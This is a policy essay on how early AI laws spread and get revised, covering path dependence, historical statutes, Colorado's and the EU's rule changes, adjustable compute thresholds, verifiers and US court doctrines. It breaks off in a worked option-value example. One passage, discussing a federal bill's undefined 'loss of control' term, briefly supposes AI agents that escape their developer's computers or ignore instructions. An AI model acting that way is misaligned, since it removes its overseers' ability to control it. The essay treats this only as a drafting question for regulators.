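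The value of acting early depends on whether later legislatures copy earlier laws. If they do, a state that acts first can influence many other laws, but its mistakes will spread too. If they respond separately to the same events and advice, they would probably have passed something similar anyway, and the first state gains little influence by hurrying. The evidence for copying is strong among the American texts and much weaker abroad.

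Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session, and he can now model it on either California's law or the federal FRONTIER Act. If the new text includes the FRONTIER Act's spending tiers, he will almost certainly have taken them from Congress, because none of the three state laws has them. If he keeps the $500 million line, California's version will still be the one that states copy, even though the federal bill's sponsors have abandoned that line.

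## How hard early rules are to change

California's legislature set its $500 million revenue threshold in a late amendment, and it could change the threshold with another. Whether it would do so is separate from whether other states copy the figure. A rule can persist in the state that passed it because companies have already paid to comply, some groups benefit from it, or an agency has organised its work around it. A repeal may also have to get through too many votes, and courts may have based decisions on the rule's wording.

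### Increasing returns

The political scientist Paul Pierson brought these causes together in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He took the term "increasing returns" from economics, where it describes a choice that becomes more attractive than the alternatives the longer people stick with it. The economist Brian Arthur had traced the effect in technology to high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and the expectation that the leading option will win.

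Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first three draws are red, four of the five balls are red and the next draw has an 80% chance of being red. After a hundred draws, one more red ball changes that chance by less than a percentage point. Small events therefore matter much more early on than they do later, and nobody can predict at the start which colour will dominate.

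Compliance costs can have this effect in law. Suppose a company must spend $3 million to set up its procedures under either of two rules. Complying with the existing rule then costs $2 million a year, while complying with a better one would cost $1.5 million. Before it has spent anything, the company prefers the better rule. Once it has set up for the existing rule, switching would cost another $3 million to save $500,000 a year, and would take six years to pay for itself. The company might therefore lobby for reform in the year before the law takes effect and against reform two years later.

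Pierson thought early rules were especially hard to change in politics. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but a legislature with a bad law has no rival to replace it. Politicians may also face an election before a reform's benefits appear. And constitutions are designed to make laws hard to change, by creating veto points, the stages at which someone can block a bill. If a federal bill has to clear two committees, two floor votes and the president, with an independent 70% chance at each, its overall chance of becoming law is 0.7^5, or about 17%.

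Veto points can preserve a law that hardly anyone likes. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes the deadlock over Section 230, the 1996 provision that largely protects websites from claims over their users' posts. Both parties have wanted to narrow it, Democrats mostly to make platforms take down more harmful material and Republicans to stop platforms from suppressing conservative views. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, but the main protection is still in place.

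Pierson's account predicts that an AI law will be easiest to change between its passage and its first deadline. After that, the provisions that bring someone money should last longest. Illinois's audit requirement will create firms that depend on audit fees, and the budget of New York's new office will depend on the RAISE Act. Large developers with compliance departments may also come to defend the rules, particularly if smaller rivals find them harder to meet.

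But a law can also provoke opposition. R. Kent Weaver, another political scientist, argued in 2010 that scholars had paid too little attention to policies that undermine themselves, for instance by imposing visible burdens on people who then organise against them. An AI law may provoke opposition before it has any defenders, since companies know at once that they will have to comply, while the people it would protect often don't know that it would protect them.

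### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Robert Morris was convicted, has been in force for 40 years. According to Dickinson, Congress passed it in 1986 with a "technologically sophisticated criminal" in mind, one who broke into other people's data files. It mainly protected government and bank computers. It punished people who got into a computer without permission or "exceeded" the permission they had.

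Congress then widened the Act, letting victims sue in 1994 and extending the protection in 1996 to any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which soon meant nearly every computer connected to the internet. It kept the phrase about exceeding permission. As offices filled with computers, that phrase took on a meaning few people in 1986 would have expected. If an employer's policy allowed staff to use their computers only for work, an employee who checked her personal email had arguably exceeded her permission and committed a federal crime.

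Courts disagreed for twenty years about what "exceeds authorized access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2001 a federal appeals court let a travel company use the Act against a competitor that had collected the company's prices with the help of a former employee's inside knowledge. By 2015 four appeals courts had accepted a broad reading of the phrase and three had rejected it. Employers used the Act against departing staff, so they had a reason to want the broad reading kept.

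Congress had a chance in 2013 to settle what "exceeds authorized access" meant in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That January, the programmer Aaron Swartz killed himself while facing prosecution under the Act for downloading millions of academic articles. In June, members of both houses introduced "Aaron's Law", which would have removed the phrase and required proof that someone had got around a technical or physical barrier. The bill never reached a vote in either chamber.

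The Supreme Court narrowed the Act instead, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court ruled by six to three that a person exceeds permission only by obtaining information that is off limits to them, not by using available information for a bad purpose. The majority said a broader reading could make "using a pseudonym on Facebook" a crime.

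This correction came 35 years after the Act and 25 years after Congress extended it to most computers. It was also partial, because the Court did not decide whether a written policy alone can put information off limits. Dickinson treats the Act as a warning against laws aimed at a particular technology. That is fair for the phrase about exceeding permission, but the Act as a whole may have lasted simply because people still want hacking to be a crime. Even Aaron's Law would have kept hacking illegal. A law's long life is therefore not enough to show that increasing returns kept it in place.

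### Steamboats and red flags

Two sets of transport laws from the nineteenth century took about as long to correct, although they had opposite faults.

American steamboats were fast and competitive, and they were prone to explosions. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That summer Congress passed a safety law requiring federal judges to appoint inspectors, but the law did not define a safe boiler and required only "suitable" lifeboats. The judges knew little about steam engines, and most people who understood them had a stake in the business.

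In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson after racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later. It required inspectors to test boilers under water pressure and check that builders had used approved materials, and it required pilots and engineers to have licences. Enforcement was still largely local, however. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. Congress created a centralised inspection service in 1871, 33 years after its first steamboat safety law, and the Coast Guard later took over the service's work.

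Britain's early law on self-propelled road vehicles was too strict. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and limited speed to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines weighing 12 tons or more, which frightened horses and had already caused deaths. Railway companies and the carriage trade also wanted to hold back a competitor. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead. In 1896, 31 years after the original Act, it freed light vehicles from the crew and walker requirements and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour.

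The two corrections had different causes. Newspaper reports of wrecks pushed Congress towards stricter rules. The harm from Parliament's rules was harder to see because it consisted of cars that nobody had built, and the rules changed only after motoring enthusiasts and would-be manufacturers had organised. Companies usually complain quickly about a rule that hurts them, but if the rule is strict enough, the companies that would complain may never form.

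The 31 years also overstate how long Parliament took to respond to the car. Carl Benz patented his in 1886, and few petrol cars had reached British roads before 1895. Measured from then, Parliament corrected the law quickly. Critics answer that the law kept British engineers from developing cars while France and Germany took the lead. Both accounts may be partly true, and there is no way to observe how the car would have developed in Britain without the law.

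The law-review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) concludes that AI laws need technical expertise, central oversight and ways to adapt. The steamboat case supports the first two, but Congress already had a way to adapt because it could amend the law at any time. It mostly acted after people had died, which is a poor method when the first accident might be a catastrophe.

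### AI rules that governments have already changed

Governments have changed some early AI rules far sooner than these histories would suggest.

| Rule | Adopted | Change | Time | Who brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | 15 months | A new president |
| Colorado AI Act, start date | May 2024 | Delayed, August 2025 | 15 months | Governor and legislature, under pressure from business |
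| Colorado AI Act, contents | May 2024 | Replaced, May 2026 | 24 months | The same, including the original sponsor |
| EU AI Act, start of high-risk duties | June 2024 | Delayed, July 2026 | 25 months | European Commission, then Parliament and member governments |

The executive order was the easiest to undo. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, without a vote in Congress. Some of its effects outlasted it. The government's testing centre, founded within days of the order, is still running under a different name, and legislators had already copied the order's compute threshold.

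In the EU, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards committees had not finished their work. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the ones for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

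Colorado went furthest with a 2024 Act that required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in high-risk systems and was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it from the start and called a special session in August 2025. Lawmakers could not agree on amendments, so they delayed the Act until 30 June 2026 (Akin Gump, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025).

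On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed to pause the dispute, and on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement bill four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May.

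The lawsuit probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction. A working group that Polis set up had proposed substantial changes the month before xAI sued, StateScoop reports, and the legislative session was about to end anyway. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original Act, also sponsored its replacement. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time", he said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

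The new Act drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, along with the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and offer a human review. Some of the changes did not help business. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new Act has no exemption for small companies and no longer protects companies that follow a recognised risk-management standard.

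The new Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. The attorney general's department adopted the final rules in late November. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from then to ask a court to block the Act. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court decides that request.

These changes fit Pierson's account better than they first seem to. Colorado and the EU made them before companies had to obey the rules, so few companies had paid the full cost of complying and no group yet depended on the rules for income. Colorado's Act also fits Weaver's account, because a governor, an industry and a federal department opposed it before it had helped any job applicants.

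### Undoing state laws from Washington

Preemption would let Congress undo the laws of many states at once. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters had chosen a type of bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, but the moratorium still failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly accepted a five-year version, then withdrew her support and forced a vote on 1 July, in which the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1. A second attempt, in the yearly defence bill, failed in December.

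President Trump then signed an executive order. Because a president cannot repeal a state law, the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado had threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed a related effort at the Federal Communications Commission.

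The lawsuits had more effect. The Colorado case was the first in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The Justice Department objected to the duty to prevent unintentional discrimination, and the replacement Act leaves that duty out. But Colorado's leaders already wanted to revise their law, so the case does not show that a lawsuit would make a state change a law it wanted to keep.

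The veto points that kept Congress from preempting state laws in 2025 would also make a federal moratorium hard to reverse once passed, unless Congress gave it an expiry date. A state can amend its own statute in two weeks, as Colorado did, but it could not undo a federal law that barred it from doing so.

### Dates, orders and definitions

These cases suggest that start dates and executive orders are easy to change, while statutory definitions and structures may not be. One person can change an executive order. Legislators can delay a start date without agreeing on a better rule, and Colorado's did so in 2025 because they could not agree on anything else.

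Even start dates don't always change. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to give companies at least a year to comply after the final rules or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's department kept the 1 January date and promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

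The evidence on definitions is mixed. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems but kept the category. Colorado replaced almost every duty in its Act and abolished the "high-risk" class on which the original Act was built, but it kept the division between developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) and the idea of a "consequential decision". Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement* notes that this term still covers many of the same areas, such as jobs, housing and insurance. Definitions can evidently change within two years if the law has not taken effect.

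How long a rule has been in force may therefore matter more than whether it is a date or a definition. We can't separate the two factors using the AI cases, because there are only three, the oldest dates from October 2023, and only the executive order was in operation when it was undone. The sample is also biased, since the table leaves out laws that nobody tried to change. California's SB 53 will be more informative, because companies have had to comply with it since January 2026. If they oppose a cheaper replacement in a few years because they have already paid to comply with the current law, that will be the first strong evidence for Pierson's account in AI law.

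## Rules designed to be updated

If companies and agencies adapt to a rule once it is in force, drafters should decide before it passes how it can be changed later. They can write a way to revise it into the statute, so that updating the rule doesn't require passing an amendment in a divided legislature. Someone else then has to decide when the rule should change, and these arrangements tend to fail when that person lacks the power, information or will to act.

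### Thresholds a regulator can change

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations as algorithms and hardware improve. Each change is a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can't use this power to rewrite the duties of companies above the threshold, because the EU treaties let it alter only "non-essential" parts of a law. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This second power could cover a model like DeepSeek's V3, which is at a third of the threshold.

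The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art". That suits a rule about the most advanced models of the day better than a rule about dangerous ones. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after the most advanced models have reached 10^27 and the Commission has raised the threshold above 3 × 10^25.

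California's SB 53 gives officials much less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology has to advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The definitions change only if legislators pass a bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the Great American AI Act took a similar approach, with yearly recommendations from the head of the federal testing centre starting by 2028. Legislators can easily ignore such advice, but it gives any legislator who wants to update the law an official text to introduce.

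The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The under secretary would have to aim for levels that cover the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the others, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware.

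Those two kinds of progress pull in opposite directions. Cheaper hardware lets more companies cross a fixed line, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Ball puts the gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year, or a factor of five. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would in two years take

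10^26 ÷ 5^2 = 4 × 10^24

The bill requires the official to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase is warranted. If models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The sponsors presumably wanted to assure small companies that officials could not extend the law to them without Congress. Congress could give the same assurance by letting the official lower a threshold for a year while it decided whether to keep the change.

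### If-then rules

An if-then rule applies once a model is found to have a particular ability, so drafters don't have to guess how much computation will produce a dangerous ability, or when. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that finds this ability in its model must make sure customers can't easily use it. Companies already have such rules in their safety policies, and Anthropic followed one when it added protections to Claude Opus 4.

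A test result triggers the rule, and the developer usually runs the test. The rule doesn't cover a danger that its drafters left off the list, however serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise further problems. Experts still disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Some of these abilities and tendencies may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers also have a reason not to look for a danger if finding it brings new duties.

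Legislators can partly remove the incentive to avoid testing by changing the burden of proof. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, though it had not proved one. If a statute worked the same way, the extra duties would apply to a developer unless its tests showed that they were unnecessary, so a company would gain nothing by avoiding tests. The statute would still need another rule, based on company size or computation, to determine which developers had to test.

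The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also depend on a condition. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding, or preliminarily determining, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, unless it provided otherwise, so the developer could not escape it by teaching a new model to imitate the old one. The drawback is that the risk must be imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses earlier.

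### Principles first, detailed rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with detailed rules, such as a requirement to test a model by a particular protocol. Companies can follow a detailed rule more easily and regulators can enforce it more cheaply, but it may soon be out of date and encourages companies to tick boxes. A broad principle adapts better but leaves companies less sure of what to do.

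Schuett and colleagues would therefore start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and make the law more specific as knowledge improves. They would make this choice separately for each requirement, so a legislature could write one duty as a detailed rule from the start and leave another broad for years.

They also list the assumptions behind this advice, and accept that someone who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, although developers' incentives differ from the public's. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are good enough. Regulators' ability to judge is the most doubtful assumption. Checking a safety practice is usually easier than designing one, but a company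 that knows much more than its regulator can make a poor practice look adequate.

Broad principles can fail without close oversight, as British financial regulation shows. Before the 2008 crisis, the Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles such as a duty to organise a firm's affairs responsibly. In March 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that this approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". He promised more intrusive supervision, which the authority could have provided under the same principles.

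A principle can also stay vague indefinitely if nobody has a duty to make it specific. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, and would require a review of them every year. That timetable is reasonable for a law based on practices that companies had been publishing for almost three years.

### Duties to manage risk

A legislature can instead leave the choice of methods to companies permanently. The political scientists Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article. The law requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it, as the state AI laws do with safety plans. The company can adopt a better test as soon as one exists, without waiting for an official, but it can't stop planning or change which kinds of catastrophe the plan has to address.

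Britain moved towards this approach offshore after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators now need the regulator to accept a "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough. Some statistical evidence for the approach comes from pollution control. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states with compulsory pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. She could measure the effect because companies reported those releases every year, but nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI safety plan prevented.

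Companies may also treat the plan as paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a recent safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft must be safe after 30 years of service. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a series of harmless releases as evidence that its next model is safe.

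### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have funded the federal testing centre from 2027 to 2029. Congress would therefore have had to decide at about the same time whether to keep displacing state laws and whether to keep funding the centre.

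If Congress had then done nothing about preemption, the state laws would have come back into force, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. But the draft also barred states from establishing new laws of this kind in the meantime, so California's SB 53 would probably have returned with its 2025 definitions.

A sunset clause also changes who needs the votes. Critics of a permanent law have to get a repeal past every committee and chamber that could block it, whereas supporters of a law with a sunset clause have to get a renewal past them. Congress originally set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date forces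 politicians to decide whether to keep a law, but not to consider how well it worked. A statute can make that more likely by requiring an independent evaluation several months before the deadline.

The three-year limit on preemption may not survive. Saxena reports that preemption drew more opposition than any other part of the draft, even with an expiry date. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described a narrower preemption clause in its July summary of the FRONTIER Act and gave no expiry date.

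### Regulating the company instead of the model

Drafters can also look for a rule that needs fewer updates. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI companies change more slowly than their models, and that legislators without technical training can follow changes in the companies more easily. They propose entity-based regulation, which attaches duties to a company instead of a particular model or use. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

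Research spending may track risk better than training compute does, because it pays for whatever currently makes AI more capable. When developers moved from larger training runs to reasoning models, some of the new models fell below the compute thresholds, but the companies kept spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, which did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it.

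Legislators who set a compute threshold would also have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate training data or to repeat part of a run that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, they would have to decide whether all its later use counts as training. Two states with the same threshold could decide these questions differently and so cover different models.

Some dangers come from an AI company as a whole rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might own one model that is a skilled agent but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky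 overnight. It makes more sense to regulate drugs one at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

This is a good argument for supervising companies, but a weaker one for a particular dollar figure. Spending is still a proxy for danger, and it rises when companies bid up the salaries of AI researchers, even though this doesn't make any model more dangerous.

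Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also does not cover a small company with a dangerous model. They accept that it would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer, though they would spend heavily on protecting infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need separate supervision, because new dangers would probably appear there first.

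A large company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as banking regulators do with companies under common control. Evasion would also be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only companies linked "through an intermediary", so a parent and a subsidiary it owns directly might not count. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by including direct control.

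Moving abroad would not necessarily free a company from a country's rules, since the country can apply them to everyone who sells there. A national law would be harder to apply to a company that builds a model abroad and uses it only for its own research, whether coverage depended on computation or money.

The FRONTIER Act combines spending and compute thresholds. Its spending tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. But a company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models would have no obligations under the bill.

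### Licensed private verifiers

Governments can also license private organisations to choose and revise the tests. Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would have licensed such organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits over injuries caused by their AI. The bill did not pass that year.

Ball proposed a similar exchange in his 2025 paper on private governance, written while he was a fellow at Fathom. Developers that joined and met a higher standard of care would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model, but they would still be liable under civil-rights and consumer-protection law. The government could license any number of private bodies, which would compete on cost and technical standards. Because joining would be voluntary, the scheme would have to offer companies something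 better than ordinary law.

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to explain how they would keep their methods up to date. Licensed verifiers would have to report within seven days if a model's new abilities invalidated an earlier finding that the risks were under control. Verifiers could therefore change how they test without a new regulation, but they could not change the bill's standard, which weighs a model's benefits against its risks.

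The under secretary would do most of the checking of the verifiers and could order a repeat assessment at any time. A verifier could lose its licence for using obsolete methods. It would also lose its licence if models it had approved fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The bill would leave victims little legal recourse, because it makes licensed verifiers immune from suit over catastrophes involving the models they assess. Victims could sue only if wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some protection may be necessary, since a small testing firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But under the bill, a careless verifier would be accountable mainly to the official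 who licensed it.

The same official could also keep the system from starting by granting no licences. The largest developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary first licenses one with room for a new client. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for granting a licence, so an administration that disliked the idea could prevent the duty from ever taking effect.

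### One testing duty written four ways

Suppose a law requires outside experts to test certain AI models for help with biological weapons and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Legislators could define the models it covers in four ways:

- a fixed line of 10^26 training operations;
- the same line, with a regulator who may raise or lower it;
- any model that a screening test shows to be capable of serious help with either kind of attack;
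- every model from a company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous year.

The 2024 model is the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The reasoning model is OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the "mini" models reached 10^26. The internal agent is a hypothetical system that a large company finishes training in spring 2026, using 5 × 10^25 operations, and uses only for its own research. If the company ran a screening test, it would find that the agent can carry out a serious cyberattack alone.

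Suppose the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 persuades the regulator to change the adjustable line. The regulator proposes a line of 3 × 10^25 in January 2025 and completes the rule in July. If companies then get 180 days' notice, as the FRONTIER Act would require for an increase, the new line applies from January 2026.

| Form of the rule | Llama 3.1 (2024) | o3-mini (2025) | Internal agent (2026) |
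|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | No | Probably not | No |
| Adjustable line | Not at release; yes from January 2026 | Probably not at release | Yes |
| Capability trigger | No, on Meta's own tests | No, on OpenAI's own tests | Yes, once the company tests it |
| Company size | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the start |

The fixed line doesn't cover the agent, the only one of the three that is clearly dangerous. The adjustable line does, but only because the regulator in this example had the power to lower it and chose a good number more than a year in advance. The FRONTIER Act's version would not cover the agent. The adjustable line also starts to cover Llama 3.1 about 18 months after Meta published the weights, when nobody could recall the copies.

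The capability trigger is best at sorting the three models by danger, but it may do so too late, because the company could use the agent for months before running the screening test unless the law set a date for it. The company-size rule avoids that delay, but it also requires testing two models that their developers had found to pose limited risks.

The choice of examples favours the company-size rule, because Meta, OpenAI and the hypothetical company all spend heavily. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in the same month as o3-mini. The rule would have covered R1 only if DeepSeek's total research spending was high enough, and outside estimates of that spending vary widely. Combining rules would work better than using any of the four alone. Large companies, and any other developer above a low compute threshold, could be required to run screening tests, and the results could determine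 which models need outside experts.

### What American courts allow

In the United States, a rule that relies on an agency to keep it current also has to survive in court. From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's reasoning may persuade them.

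This matters for technology because an agency could once change its reading of a law as circumstances changed, as long as the new reading was also reasonable. Now a court's decision about the best meaning will normally stand until Congress amends the text. For example, the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a "loss of control" of a model but does not define the phrase. If a court decided in 2028 that the phrase covered only a model that had escaped its developer's computers, officials could not later extend it to agents that stayed on those computers and ignored instructions.

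Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and courts will respect that within limits. The power to raise a numerical threshold is fairly secure because the bill specifies who may change which number and on what grounds.

The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a little-known provision of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources, and the Court found the provision too vague to allow this. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could update the minimum requirements for safety plans "as appropriate". If they used those words to require government approval before every large training run, a court would probably ask for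 clearer authority. The emergency power to suspend a model is safer from this challenge because the bill explicitly grants it.

Legislators thus have to choose between granting a broad power, which courts may narrow, and a specific one, which requires legislators to foresee what officials will need. The problem could grow as AI becomes more important to the economy, since a decision that looks routine today could affect enough money in five years to count as a major question. These doctrines limit federal agencies, but California's legislature could let its Department of Technology change SB 53's thresholds, subject to the state's own constitution and courts.

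### Whether anyone has used these powers

As far as the public record shows, no government has yet used an updating power to change which frontier models or developers a law covers. The EU threshold is still 10^25, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines explained how it would apply the Act without changing that figure. California's first recommendations are due in January, on the day New York's law takes effect. The federal powers have been proposed in bills but not enacted.

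The Commerce Department came closest to having a regularly updated rule under President Biden. Executive Order 14110 required it to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definitions regularly. In its proposed rule of September 2024, the department kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the rule.

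The department tightened its limits on AI chip exports much faster, but Congress exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and consider public comments before a rule takes effect. The FRONTIER Act would require those steps for every change to its thresholds.

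## Whether there will be time to act later

Slow procedures for updating a law and delays in passing one do little harm if the danger also takes years to develop. People who want to wait for better evidence assume that legislators will still be able to act when it arrives. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and their methods help to work out how much depends on that assumption.

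### Option value

One example in Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's classic 1974 analysis is a choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to loggers. Loggers can still cut down a preserved forest next year, but nobody can bring back an ancient forest once it is gone. If people might soon learn that the forest is worth more than they thought, preserving it has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because they can decide after they know more. Option value exists only when more information is coming and at least one of the choices is permanent.

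People on both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is permanent, so a temporary ban keeps options open. But a law can be hard to undo too, which is a reason to wait. The economist Robert Pindyck described the same conflict in environmental policy in 2000. A power company that buys equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, but if it doesn't buy the equipment and the smoke is harmful, the damage may be permanent. Whether to act early therefore depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

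### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system is harmful. If it is, it will do damage of 100. A rule to prevent the damage costs 10.

If legislators pass the rule now, they pay 10 whether or not the system is harmful. The rule may also fail through misfit, with probability m, and then a harmful system does its damage anyway. The expected loss is

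10 + 0.2 × 100 × m = 10 + 20m

If they wait, they find out whether the system is harmful. If it is harmless, they pay nothing. If it is harmful, there is a probability q that they have lost the chance to act and suffer the full damage. Otherwise they pass a rule that works, at a cost of 10. The expected loss is

0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 18q

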